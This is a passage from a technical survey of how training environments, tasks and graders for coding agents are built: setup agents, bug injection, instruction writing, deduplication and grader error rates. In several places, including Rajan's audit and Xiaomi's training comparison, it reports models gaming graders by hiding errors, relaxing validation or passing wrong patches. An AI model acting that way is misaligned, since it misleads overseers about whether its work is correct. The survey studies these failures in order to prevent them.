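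EnvAgent uses ordinary scripts to create the workspace, run the containers and collect the logs. It uses language models to read the repository, inspect the hardware, plan the installation, write a Dockerfile and revise it after each failure. Cheng and colleagues compared it with two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, using the same models. The composite score is the share of repositories with a working container multiplied by those containers' average score on the checks.

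| Model | General agent | Built by general agent | Built by EnvAgent | Composite scores | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Codex | 21 | 48 | 26.15 / 70.07 | 46 s / 32 min |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Codex | 28 | 36 | 22.31 / 53.41 | 39 s / 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Code | 25 | 49 | 30.10 / 74.01 | 84 s / 43 min |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Code | 20 | 41 | 18.21 / 50.59 | 23 s / 12 min |

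On average, EnvAgent built 43.5 of the 54 environments, with a composite score of 62.02, and the general agents built 23.5, with a score of 24.19. Cheng and colleagues say that EnvAgent used 2 to 10 times as many tokens, but their averages per repository range from about 1.4 times with GPT-4.1-mini to about 15 times with Claude Haiku 3.5.

The same people built the agent and the benchmark, so the benchmark may favour their approach. The gap may also have arisen because the general agents did little testing. Their instructions asked for a Dockerfile that would work when built, but did not explicitly tell them to build it, and their average runs of 23 to 84 seconds left little time to build an image, read the errors and try again. The experiment therefore shows that repeated attempts help, but is weaker evidence that a specialised system is necessary. Cheng and colleagues also chose cheaper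 models to make their system's contribution easier to see, and all of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Other teams have trained models for this job. *DockSmith* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a fairly small model on records of successful set-ups and used it to build more than 30,000 environments. Adding such records to ordinary coding data raised a model's score by up to 3.37 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Chen and colleagues trained their own model and used it to build 807,693 environments from GitHub pull requests. The GLM-5 team, which develops an open-weight model, based its pipeline on RepoLaunch and built over 10,000 environments in nine languages.

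The success rates on different benchmarks vary widely:

| System | Test set | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoLaunch | 152 tasks, 8 languages | The project's tests run | 78.9% with GPT-5, 84.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 90.8% with Claude Sonnet 5 |
| SWE-Universe | 320 pull requests, 8 language groups | A script runs the code, fails before the fix and passes after it | 78.4% with its own model, 77.8% with Claude Opus 4.5 |
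| EnvPilot | 112 repositories, 9 languages | A language model judges the test run | 75.0% with an open model |
| MEnvAgent | 1,000 tasks, 10 languages | The tests fail before the fix and pass after it | 35.7% with Kimi K2, 41.1% with Gemini 3 Flash |
| DockSmith | Multi-Docker-Eval, 9 languages | The tests fail before the fix and pass after it | 39.7% with its own model, 37.7% with DeepSeek-V3.1, 35.5% with Claude Sonnet 4 |

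DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 are the only general models in the table that date from 2026. DockSmith and SWE-Universe also introduced their own models in 2026, but trained them from 2025 models. The rates near 40% are therefore weak evidence about current models. They also reflect a stricter requirement than some of the other rates. MEnvAgent with Gemini 3 Flash got the tests to pass on the fixed code in 52.0% of tasks, but the tests also failed on the old code in only 41.1%. SWE-Universe has a similar requirement, but lets the agent write its own test when the existing ones are difficult to run. RepoLaunch's 152 tasks came from benchmarks that people had already checked, so a working environment was known to exist for each. Many of the tasks belong to well-known projects such as Django and Redis, for which setup instructions are easy to find.

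Researchers disagree about how hard Python projects are to set up. Li and colleagues call Python set-up on Linux "very trivial", whereas *SetupX* (2026) chose 100 Python repositories for its benchmark because packaging practices vary and many packages depend on compiled libraries. Python does seem easier than C and C++, since Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 95% of Python tasks and 53% of C and C++ tasks in SWE-Universe's tests. But a given project may still be difficult. Li and colleagues found that about a third of the repositories that seemed to need only one standard command still produced errors.

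### One working build and thousands of identical ones

These benchmarks mostly give an agent one repository and check the result once. A training run may start the same environment thousands of times over several weeks, on many machines and often without a network. If a package changes halfway through, the same solution can earn a reward in the first week and none in the third, and the falling pass rate will look as if the model has got worse. The success rates above don't measure whether an environment still works a month later or how often its tests fail at random.

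RepoLaunch's evaluation is closest to the real job because it also requires commands that rebuild the project and a program that reads the test results. Li and colleagues compared RepoLaunch with SWE-agent, a general coding agent, using Claude Sonnet 5 for both. SWE-agent built 124 of the 152 projects but produced the correct fail-to-pass tests for only 80 (53% of the total). RepoLaunch built 138 and produced the correct tests for 127 (84%). SWE-agent built 95 projects with GPT-5, so the newer model has made the first working build much easier for a general agent, but the two systems still differ by about 31 percentage points on the complete job.

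People who collect training tasks can discard the ones that fail. Li and colleagues started with 8,100 pull requests in six language groups and ended with 1,077 tasks. A model first rejected more than half because of their descriptions. Of the 3,320 that remained, 622 failed to build. Another 1,341 environments passed every earlier step but were dropped at the end because they had no usable fail-to-pass test.

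Discarding failures also changes what the model practises on. RepoLaunch's failures to build C and C++ projects occurred in 61% of cases because a command exceeded the 30-minute limit or ran out of memory. Large, slow projects are therefore more likely to drop out of the collection, although many professional programmers work on such code. A customer who wants an environment for a particular product cannot replace it with an easier repository, so if the build fails, someone has to finish the installation by hand.

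## Where do task instances come from, and how are their instructions written?

A task needs an instruction, a starting state, a reference solution and a grader, as well as a container in which the tests run. Some sources supply most of these parts, while others supply only a subject.

### Mining pull requests

As in the `parse_duration` example, a merged pull request can supply the starting state, the reference solution and the tests. The original bug report, which GitHub calls an issue, can serve as the instruction. The builder mainly has to make the old software run.

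Few pull requests have all of these parts. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) gives typical search criteria. The repository should have recent activity, a recognizable testing framework, more than 10,000 lines of code and signs of real use, such as 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). The pull request must explicitly resolve an issue and add or edit tests.

The pipeline in *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) started with 29.5 million pull requests from 145,000 repositories and ended with 32,079 tasks, about one in 920. Requiring tests caused the first big drop, and requiring a linked issue as well cut the number of candidates almost tenfold. The remaining tasks are mostly small, with a median change of 34 lines in three files.

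Chen and colleagues got a much higher yield for SWE-Universe than SWE-rebench V2 did. They started with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and filtered them to about a million candidates, which they turned into 717,122 environments. They then added 90,571 from pull requests without an issue, using the title and description as the instruction. In total, that is about one environment for every 41 pull requests. Several differences between the pipelines could explain the gap. For example, SWE-Universe lets an agent write a test when the existing ones are hard to run, while SWE-rebench V2 drops some repositories to save on set-up costs.

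Specialized fields have less source material. *Robo-SWE* (2026), a collection of tasks from robotics software, narrowed 61,655 merged pull requests to 1,567 candidates before trying to build any of them.

### Putting bugs into working code

Instead of looking for old bugs, a builder can add new ones to a project that already runs. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, did this for 128 Python repositories:

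1. An agent installs the latest version of the project and runs its tests. A person checks the installation, which takes about seven minutes, and confirms that more than 80% of the tests pass.
2. A program or a language model produces candidate bugs.
3. The pipeline applies each candidate to the code and runs the tests. It keeps the candidate if at least one test that used to pass now fails.
4. A language model receives the bug, one of the failing tests and the test output, and writes an issue with code that reproduces the fault.

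When a task is made by adding a bug to working code, no one has to write a reference solution, because undoing the change repairs the code. The project's own tests grade the attempted fix. The instruction has to be invented, though, because no user ever reported the bug.

Yang and colleagues compared several ways of producing bugs:

| Method | How it works | Candidates that break a test | Cost per candidate | Median lines changed |
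|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify | A model receives a function and adds a mistake | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 3 |
| Rewrite | A model receives only a function's header and description, and writes the rest again | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 24 |
| Procedural | A program makes a random change, such as removing a condition or swapping an operator | 40.2% | 0¢ | 5 |
| Reverse a pull request | A model undoes an old change in the current code | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 14 |
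| Combine | A program merges several bugs from the same file or module | 96.9% | 0¢ | 11 |

In the repaired `parse_duration`, a procedural change might replace the multiplication by 60 with an addition. "2h" would then give 62 instead of 120, and the existing tests would catch it.

Modified functions, the cheapest model-written bugs, were the least useful for training. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a stronger model's successful rollouts, without reinforcement learning, using the same number of rollouts for each method of creating bugs. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 9.2% of the tasks after training on reversed pull requests, 8.8% after rewritten functions, 8.6% after procedural bugs and 5.7% after modified functions. The margins of error are about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so only the last result stands out.

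The 50,137 tasks cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of human work. The $1,360 included issue texts for only 10,000 bugs. At the reported 2.54 cents each, issue texts for the rest would have added about $1,000.

A general model asked to invent bugs may keep producing familiar ones. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who are not the SWE-Universe team, therefore trained a model to turn correct code into faulty code, using 13,407 real fixes in reverse. In one version, this model describes the change in words, and a second model makes the edit without being told that it will cause a bug. With up to five attempts per starting point, this version produced a usable bug in 94.0% of cases, compared with 72.2% for the best rewriting method.

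Three software engineers then compared the artificial bugs with real ones and chose which they would be more likely to meet at work. They picked the artificial bug in 61.2% of cases. A perfect imitation should score about 50%, so this measures how typical a bug looks more than how authentic it is. The tasks were also hard for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which solved 33% of them compared with 92% of SWE-bench Verified, although vague issue text can lower a pass rate as well as a difficult bug can.

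### Removing a feature

Injected bugs tend to be small, but the feature-removal tasks that Reflection has to protect against leaks are larger. To make one, an agent deletes a substantial feature and its tests, then writes a feature request describing the missing behaviour. In the library with `parse_duration`, it might delete all the code that reads durations and leave the code that prints them.

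The deleted code serves as the reference solution, so nobody has to write one. The deleted tests may call internal functions by names that a new programmer has no reason to choose, so Reflection uses hidden integration tests, which check the feature from outside and allow different designs. The repository's remaining tests must pass after the removal, and the hidden tests must fail without the feature and pass when the original code is restored. Each task must pass three such trials under the resource limits used in training. Reflection also has adversarial agents search the image for remnants of the deleted code and try to pass the tests with them.

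In *FrogNano* (2026), a model writes even more of the task. It starts from a snapshot of a real repository, which provides only the software and its older tests, and writes the problem, the reference solution and the hidden tests. This lets the pipeline produce new tasks during training that suit the agent's current ability.

### Terminal tasks

Many jobs on a command line, such as repairing a server or converting data, have no pull request behind them. Reflection generates such tasks in three stages:

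1. A model looks through web pages for material that could support a terminal task. Alternatively, a program picks a combination from a taxonomy, a classification that includes 20 subject categories and 182 narrower domains.
2. A model turns this seed into a task description, with settings for its tone and level of detail.
3. A coding agent builds the full task in a sandbox. It has ten rounds to pass a set of automatic and model-based checks, after which Reflection abandons the task.

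The result is a folder in Harbor format, a common layout for the instruction, the container recipe, the reference solution and the tests. A web page supplies only the subject and some technical detail, so all four have to be written.

*GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) describes two similar pipelines. In one, a model invents variations on real tasks, a second agent builds them, and a third looks for errors and shortcuts. In the other, an agent builds a task from a web page, runs Harbor's validation script on it, and revises the task until it passes. Because the same agent writes the solution and the tests, if it misunderstands the page, both may contain the same mistake and the solution may still pass.

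Other pipelines give the agent more material. *Meta-Task* (2026) supplies a finished example, chosen from 100 that people had checked, and a tool for downloading real files from GitHub and Hugging Face. *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) replaces the flat taxonomy with a network of skills. It connects two skills if one leaves the machine in a state where the other can begin, so a path through the network gives a plausible sequence of work.

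Recordings of people using a terminal are a richer source because the commands they typed can serve as the reference solution. To build the benchmark *TerminalWorld* (2026), an agent worked out what software each recording needed, built a container and reran the commands, repairing the container until they finished without an error. This produced 5,035 environments. A command can finish without an error and still give the wrong result, so each task also needs tests of the outcome.

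### Experts and office applications

When experts write tasks, as the lawyers did for Mercor, they get a realistic problem from their past projects and little else. They still have to create an expected answer, grading criteria and files that contain no confidential information.

One founder told Barber and Denain that creating good tasks depends more on domain knowledge and expert prompting than on machine-learning skills. Other interviewees mentioned knowing how people use the tools and having long experience with current models. One thought that a heavy user of Claude Code might know the limits of these models better than an AI researcher. These are opinions from people in the business, and nobody has measured the effect. But they make sense, because a task writer has to find realistic work that the model can't yet do reliably.

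Reflection found vendors' tasks good and difficult but expensive, so it also generates office-work tasks automatically. Given a real professional document and an occupation, an agent writes a manager's request, two to five reference files, model answers and a weighted rubric. The agent and the model that checks its work belong to the same family, so Reflection has a model from another family vote on the accepted tasks. Only about 42% pass this second check, though Reflection doesn't report how often the second model was right.

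One replica of an office application can support many tasks, so a new task doesn't need new software. Someone must still write the request, add suitable records and define the correct result. The replica also has to work properly. A researcher at an AI laboratory complained to Barber and Denain that many website clones are too buggy to be useful.

In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead write the tasks before building the application. Their system, Agent World Model, starts with the names of 100 popular websites and has a language model invent 1,000 applications, such as shops and travel services. The model writes ten tasks for each application. It then designs a database that can support those tasks, fills it with sample records, and writes the tools that agents use to read and change it. Finally, for each task, it writes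 code that compares the database before and after a rollout.

This order ensures that the application has the functions its tasks need. If code fails to run, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to fix the code. Generation cost about $57 per 100 samples, or well under a dollar per environment. But Wang and colleagues accepted errors in up to 10% of cases at each stage to save money, and no stage produces a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.6% of the tasks, and some of the rest may be impossible.

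### What the published counts include

Developers often announce the size of their collections, but they count different things:

| Collection | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5* | Over 10,000 environments | Issues with matching pull requests, in nine languages |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | About 800,000 task instances | Apparently injected bugs, in at least nine languages |
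| Agent World Model, by Wang and colleagues | 1,000 environments | 10,000 tasks and 35,062 tools |
| Beam's training pool, by Reflection | Nearly 1 million tasks | Coding, terminal and office tasks, plus mathematics, science and web search |

GLM-5's 10,000 environments hold about as many tasks as Agent World Model's 1,000 environments, because each GLM-5 environment is made from one issue and its fix. The GLM-5 paper gives inconsistent totals. One passage gives over 10,000 environments for software issues and terminal tasks together, while a more detailed passage gives over 10,000 for software issues alone and thousands more for terminal tasks.

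The 800,000 figure for Qwen3-Coder-Next is even less clear. It may refer to injected bugs, mined tasks or a mixture, since Alibaba's team both mined pull requests and injected bugs into existing collections. The figure comes at the end of the paragraph on injected bugs, but it is very close to the 807,693 mined environments of SWE-Universe, which appears to be the same mining pipeline.

### The instruction as a specification

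The agent gets the instruction and the repository but not the hidden tests, so everything the tests require must be stated in the instruction or follow from what the agent can find in the repository.

Real issues often fall short of this because people wrote them for maintainers who already knew the project. Suppose the maintainers of `parse_duration` agreed in a discussion that an unknown unit, such as in "5x", should raise a `ValueError`, and the pull request tests for this. The user's issue mentions only "1h30m". An agent that returns 0 for "5x" has made a reasonable choice but still fails. An agent also fails if a test calls a function that the fix introduced, since it cannot guess the function's name. The model that screens candidates for *Robo-SWE* checks for tests that require such unstated details, and for unclear issues.

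A builder can also repair the instruction. The GLM-5 team adds the requirements an implementation must meet to pass the tests. For pull requests without an issue, *SWE-rebench V2* has a model write the instruction from the pull request's description and code change. A model that has read the change may describe the repair as well as the problem. A reflection step checks each instruction for leaked solutions and for references to attachments or discussions the agent cannot open. It rewrites the instructions it can fix and checks them again.

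Including a failing test in a task's instructions can also do harm. Yang and colleagues trained one model on tasks with ordinary issue texts and another on tasks whose instructions contained a failing test. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified, 7.7% and 7.3%, were too close to separate. But the first model tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of 500 tasks, while the second did so in only 127, having learned to skip a step that programmers need when they aren't given a test.

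An instruction can be complete without being long. Reflection gives two versions of a task in which the agent merges two branches (separate lines of development) of a Git repository. The low-specificity version is a casual request of a few sentences. The agent should merge the login and logging branches into the main one with proper merge commits, keep both sets of changes, and leave a clean repository in which the tests pass. The high-specificity version sets this out as lists and adds further rules:

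- The project's own tests must cover the new behaviour from both branches.
- The agent may not rewrite the history or force changes onto a branch.
- It may not delete a file that came from either branch unless the conflict is truly unresolvable.
- It may not install more packages.

Reflection lets short versions of instructions leave out what the agent can infer from the context, the environment or common sense. An agent might infer that it shouldn't delete files, but not that it has to extend the project's tests. A grader that still checked for those tests would reject work that was correct under the short version, so the builder must adjust the grader whenever the shorter wording drops a real requirement.

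For `parse_duration`, a low-specificity instruction could be:

> `parse_duration` gets "1h30m" wrong. Can you fix it without breaking the inputs that already work?

This is enough if the agent can see an existing test that expects 120 for "2h", because it can work out that the result should be in minutes. A high-specificity version could be:

> Correct `parse_duration(text)` so that it returns the total duration in minutes as an integer.
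>
> - The text consists of one or more pairs of a whole number and a unit, with no spaces. The units are `h` for hours and `m` for minutes.
> - `parse_duration("1h30m")` must return 90, and `parse_duration("2h")` must still return 120.
> - If the text contains any other unit, raise a `ValueError`.
> - Keep the function's name and argument, and do not add packages.

The grader can test "5x" with the second version, but with the first it can do so only if the repository's documentation specifies what should happen. Neither version explains how to repair the function. If the writer added "use `re.findall` and add up the results", the agent would only have to type in the answer.

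Builders use both kinds because real users write both. Reflection also varies the tone, and says this kept its generated tasks from becoming too similar. Yang and colleagues saw a related effect with issue texts. Successful rollouts contained 379 different actions when the texts came from fixed templates, compared with 550 when a model wrote each one individually.

Questions outside programming have the same problem. If the reference answer to a physics question is 3.5 m/s, a grader may accept or reject 3.51 m/s, and the result can depend on whether the solver used 9.8 or 9.81 m/s² for gravity. Reflection rewrites such questions to specify the units, the precision and the constants.

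### Selecting the whole set

Good tasks can still make a poor training set if many are nearly the same. Reflection gathered several million tasks and kept nearly a million after filtering for quality, difficulty and variety.

To find near-duplicates, it splits each text into all its overlapping sequences of seven characters. It then compares the sets A and B from two texts using their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either:

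J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two training tasks count as duplicates if their similarity is 0.95 or above. A text of 300 characters has 294 seven-character sequences. If all of them are different, changing one character in the middle replaces seven. The two versions then share 287 of 301 sequences, a similarity of 0.953, so one of them is removed. Changing two characters that are far apart lowers the similarity to 280/308, or 0.909, so both versions stay.

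A million tasks form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare directly. Reflection uses MinHash to reduce each set to a short signature, groups texts with similar signatures, and calculates exact similarity only within these groups. This can miss duplicates, and it doesn't recognize paraphrases or translations. For terminal tasks, Reflection therefore also compares embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and labels from its taxonomies.

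Builders also balance the remaining tasks so that popular languages and projects don't dominate. The pandas library alone accounts for 2,277 tasks in SWE-smith. Reflection balances its coding tasks by language and repository, and limits the number of variants of one change. Wang and colleagues cap the most common types of application. Some evidence suggests that variety helps. When Yang and colleagues trained models on 700 rollouts from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories, scores rose with the number of repositories, though each increase helped less than the last.

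Finally, builders remove tasks that overlap with the benchmarks they will use to evaluate the model, a step called decontamination. Otherwise, a high score might only show that the model remembers the answers. Reflection lowers its similarity threshold to 0.80 when one of the two texts belongs to an evaluation, so the pair at 0.909 would now count as a match. It also excludes coding tasks whose identity or code change matches that of an evaluation task. The Qwen team removes pull requests that overlap with its benchmarks.

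Yang and colleagues go further and exclude all 12 repositories that SWE-bench uses, and Chen and colleagues do the same for SWE-bench Verified when they train their bug-writing model. A model may gain from knowing a project even when it has never seen the particular bug, and removing individual tasks would not prevent that. One of Yang and colleagues' experiments gives weak evidence of this effect. They trained a model on 700 rollouts from SymPy, a mathematics library in SWE-bench, using code from before the test tasks appeared. It solved 21.2% of the SymPy test tasks, compared with 13.6% for a model trained on 100 other repositories. There were only 22 test tasks, so the difference amounts to fewer than two tasks.

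## How is a grader written to accept right work and reject wrong work?

Once the instruction is clear, the grader has to check exactly what it asks for, in solutions that nobody has seen yet. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the repaired edition of a programming benchmark, calls a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Graders make two kinds of error. A false reject denies reward to a right solution, such as a correct patch that fails because of a flaky test, and a false accept rewards a wrong one.

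### What the two errors do to training

Let s be the true solve rate, which is the share of rollouts that really solve the task. Let r be the false-reject rate, the share of correct rollouts that the grader rejects, and f the false-accept rate, the share of wrong rollouts that it accepts. Rollouts that are correct and rewarded make up s(1 − r) of the total, and rollouts that are wrong but rewarded make up (1 − s)f. The chance that a rewarded rollout is correct is therefore

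P(correct | rewarded) = s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)f]

Suppose that a grader rejects 10% of correct rollouts and accepts 3% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 rollouts, it gives these results:

| True solve rate | Correct and rewarded | Wrong but rewarded | Share of rewards that are deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 15 | 97% |
| 5% | 45 | 28.5 | 61% |
| 1% | 9 | 29.7 | 23% |

The grader is equally accurate in all three rows, but at a solve rate of 5% there are 19 wrong rollouts for every correct one, so a grader with even a small false-accept rate accepts many of them. Hard tasks therefore need stricter graders. For 95% of rewards to go to correct rollouts, f can be as high as 4.7% when half the rollouts are correct, but only 0.25% when 5% are.

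A stricter grader helps only if it removes false accepts. At a solve rate of 5%, lowering the false accept rate from 3% to 1% raises the share of rewards that go to correct solutions from 61% to 83%, while removing every false reject raises it only to 64%. False rejects do a different kind of harm by pushing the model away from correct steps. If a grader rejects every correct solution, only wrong ones can earn a reward, and Reflection warns that impossible questions can lead to hacking.

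The formula describes one moment in training. If the grader accepts some type of wrong solution, the model learns to produce more of it, and f rises. An average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed across graders. An f of 3% could mean that every grader accepts a few wrong solutions, or that three graders in a hundred accept almost anything.

On a yes-or-no question, a guess is rewarded about 50% of the time, however good the grader is. If a model works out the answer in 5% of rollouts and guesses in the rest, fewer than 10% of its rewards go to sound reasoning. Reflection therefore drops yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, questions with only a few possible answers (such as the rank of a matrix), and questions whose answer is a very common value such as 0, 1 or π.

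In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) estimated the share of undeserved rewards in real training data, using successful rollouts on SWE-smith tasks that Yang and colleagues had used to train a coding model. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that differed from the reference solution, and 19.4% of them behaved differently from it on an input that the issue describes. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a different order of results, but a language model judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. One of these loaded only 400 of the 589 lexers (programs that split code into its parts) that it should have. The figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on how one combines these verdicts with a second model's. The estimate is rough because no person checked the verdicts and the 12 repositories were not a random sample.

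### Kinds of grader and their weak points

For code, the usual grader is a set of tests that the agent cannot see. Tests check what the code does, so they should accept any design that works, but tests taken from an old pull request often depend on how its author wrote the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to make one of pylint's tools read type hints when it draws diagrams. The maintainers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and a hidden test file imports it by name. That name does not appear in the issue describing the task, so a correct solution without the function fails before any test in the file can run.

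Hidden tests can also leave most of the required behavior unchecked. Dan and colleagues found a task about a new cache whose tests covered only the error cases, so an agent could pass with a read function that always returns false and a write function that does nothing. Time limits can be too strict for slower languages. Reflection found that competition problems with limits set for C++, a fast language, could be impossible to solve in Python, so it lets the model use Python for only 70% of them.

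When a task changes files or records, the grader usually checks the final state of the machine. Reflection's terminal tasks mostly use short scripts that inspect files, check computed values or measure running time. If a script accepts only one file format and the instruction doesn't name it, the script rejects good work in any other format. Some of Reflection's tool-use tasks compare a hash of the final state with the expected one. A hash of everything catches every unwanted change, but it also rejects harmless differences, such as a note with slightly different wording. If a script reads only the relevant record, an agent that has to cancel one order could cancel all of them and still pass. Xiaomi therefore adds negative checks for changes to unrelated files and databases.

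It is sometimes hard for a grader to distinguish the right outcome from similar ones. In Xiaomi's security tasks, the agent has to find an input that triggers a known flaw in a program. A large C or C++ project may contain dozens of flaws that cause crashes, so a crash alone doesn't show that the agent found the right one. The benchmark CyberGym accepts an input if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. This test rejects correct inputs if the repair was incomplete, and other changes between the two versions can also affect the result. Xiaomi instead compares the error type and crash location with the original bug report. It writes the instruction from the same report, so the grader checks for the flaw that the instruction describes.

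Scientific tasks often end in a number, so the grader needs a tolerance, the largest difference from the reference answer that it accepts. For example, a ball dropped 10 metres without air resistance reaches 14.00 m/s if gravity is taken as 9.8 m/s², 14.01 m/s with 9.81, and 14.14 m/s with a careless 10. The tolerance has to be wider than the spread between acceptable methods, here 0.05%, and narrower than the smallest error that matters, here 1%. A tolerance of 0.5% rejects only the careless answer, while one of 2% accepts all three.

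Formulas need a check for equivalence instead. Reflection compares them with SymPy, but the library it started from did not recognize `sqrt(13)` as √13. The library also accepted some wrong answers because it converted them into the wrong kind of mathematical object. Reflection corrected both problems. It also limits most answers to 200 characters, partly to stop the model from hedging.

Reports and presentations have no test suite, so a language model judges them against a rubric. Reflection's judge opens the files, checks the calculations and sources, and scores each criterion separately. The reward is 1 if the combined score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Reflection weights each criterion according to its professional consequences, and these weights can determine whether a work passes. Suppose a budget report's rubric has ten criteria and a threshold of 80%. With equal weights, a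 report whose only fault is a wrong total scores 90% and passes. If the total counts five times as much as each other criterion, the same report scores 9/14, or 64%, and fails.

A rubric typically fails by accepting work that meets every criterion but would be useless to the client. To find such cases, Reflection has two models judge the same files. A rubric judge checks the criteria, and a goal judge checks whether the work achieves its purpose. If they disagree, the task may be underspecified or open to exploitation.

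A judge may also accept an answer once and reject it the next time. Xiaomi reduces this problem by using binary criteria and by checking everything it can with code, such as database values and file formats. It judges the remaining criteria several times, with the same model and with different ones, because disagreement suggests ambiguous wording. Agreement doesn't prove that the criteria are right, so an agent also compares them with real rollouts.

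Xiaomi combines tests and rubrics for some coding tasks that its models already pass often:

R = R_test × S_sol × S_beh

R_test is the test result, 1 or 0. S_sol is a score for the solution, including how it handles unusual inputs and whether it fits the surrounding code. S_beh is a score for the agent's behaviour, for instance whether it gathered evidence and checked the effects of its changes. Before training, an agent compares several rollouts of the task and writes a rubric for each of these two scores. During training, a grader agent enters the sandbox of each rollout and assigns both scores.

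Suppose two rollouts pass the tests, one with scores of 0.9 and 1.0 and the other with 0.6 and 0.8. Multiplying each pair gives rewards of 0.9 and 0.48. With tests alone, both would get 1, and if the whole group passed, the model would learn nothing from it. A rollout that fails the tests gets zero however good its code looks. The rubric can therefore reduce the reward for a false accept but cannot correct a false reject. It can also penalize good work if one of its criteria is a preference unrelated to the task. Xiaomi tries to avoid this by basing the criteria on the task, so that a choice made in one successful rollout doesn't become a rule for all of them.

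For its other coding tasks, Xiaomi mainly compares rollouts with each other. A grader model reads all the rollouts of a task together, ranks the ones that passed, and shifts some of the advantage towards the better ones. If two of four rollouts pass, and the advantage is the reward minus the mean, each pass gets +0.5 and each failure −0.5. With quality factors of 1 and 0.5, the two passing rollouts get about +0.67 and +0.33 instead. Their total is unchanged, and the failures stay at −0.5.

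In a comparison of two training runs with Xiaomi's smaller model, this extra grading kept the pass rate rising through step 52. Without it, the rollouts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the gains were hard to sustain. Separate audits found that models trained without it increasingly hid errors and relaxed validation to pass the tests. This is one comparison by the company that uses the method, but it suggests that passing tests is a poor target on its own. Grading cost about $330,000, or 12.7% of the larger model's $2.6 million run.

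### From the instruction to the checks

A builder who starts from the reference solution will tend to test whatever that solution happens to do. It is safer to start from the instruction:

1. List every requirement that the instruction states or that the agent can find in the repository. Do this before looking at the reference solution.
2. Write at least one check for each requirement. If a check has no matching requirement, delete the check or add the requirement to the instruction.
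3. Write a correct solution that differs as much as possible from the reference. The grader must accept it.
4. Write several incomplete solutions, each of which misses one requirement. The grader must reject all of them.

The grader must also accept the reference solution, but that alone says little about how it treats other solutions. For the high-specificity version of the `parse_duration` task, the first two steps could give this list:

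| Requirement | Check | Incomplete solution that it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all pairs | "1h30m" gives 90 and "2h5m" gives 125 | Returns 90 for the exact text in the instruction |
| Handle a single pair | "2h" gives 120 and "45m" gives 45 | Works only if the text contains both units |
| Return an integer | The result has the type `int` | Returns 90.0, which Python treats as equal to 90 |
| Raise a `ValueError` for any other unit | "5x" and "1h5x" both raise it | Ignores an unknown unit after a valid pair |
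| Keep the name and argument | The tests call `parse_duration(text=...)` | Renames the argument |
| Add no packages | The tests run in a fresh sandbox from the original image | Imports a package that the agent installed |

The second error case, "1h5x", is easy to forget. This plausible solution passes every other check in the table:

```python
def parse_duration(text):
    pairs = re.findall(r"(\d+)([hm])", text)
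    if not pairs:
        raise ValueError(text)
    return sum(int(n) * (60 if u == "h" else 1) for n, u in pairs)
```

The code finds no pairs in "5x" and raises the error. It finds one pair in "1h5x", ignores the rest and returns 60. A grader that tested only "5x" would accept this faulty code.

To look for false rejects, the builder could write a version that reads the text one character at a time and raises a `ValueError` with its own message. If the maintainers' test checks for the message "unknown unit", it will reject this version, even though the instruction specifies only the type of error. The correct result for the input "30m1h" is less clear. The instruction doesn't require hours to come first, but its example puts them first, and a programmer might reasonably assume that this is a rule. The builder should state the rule in the instruction or leave this input out of the tests.

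Reflection assigns these two searches to agents that can run code. Its ambiguity judge looks for false rejects by checking whether the instruction and the repository allow several reasonable implementations but the tests accept only some of them. For "30m1h", it would search the documentation for a rule about the order. Where practical, it writes an alternative solution and runs the tests to show that they reject it.

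The verifier-strength judge looks for false accepts. It lists the requirements before it sees the hidden tests or the reference solution, then checks whether violating each requirement would make a test fail. It then tries to write incomplete or incorrect solutions that pass. These count only if an agent could have found them without seeing the hidden tests. Reflection discards tasks that fail either audit. It also runs a lighter review that doesn't execute any code. Three separate model calls assess each criterion, and one valid objection is enough to reject the task.

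Such a strict rule will remove some good tasks, because the judges make mistakes too. Dan and colleagues had engineers check the problems that their agents had flagged in 200 tasks, and the engineers rejected the objections to 45 of those tasks.

People can also do the ambiguity judge's job. Whenever Dan and colleagues corrected an instruction, a second engineer wrote a solution from the new text without having seen the original task or the reference solution. They kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. One success shows that a competent programmer can pass the tests without knowing the answer, though it doesn't prove that every correct solution will pass.

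Language models have difficulty writing tests that accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones. Rajan cites a study called SWEPatchTest, in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites did both.

### How often published graders reject correct work

Two OpenAI audits give an idea of how common these faults are. The audits covered benchmarks, but the graders are the same type as those in training tasks made from pull requests.

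SWE-bench Verified had already been through a review that should have removed such faults. For each of 1,699 problems, three software engineers had looked for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and this process left 500. In 2026, OpenAI re-examined 138 of them, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults that they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of the 138:

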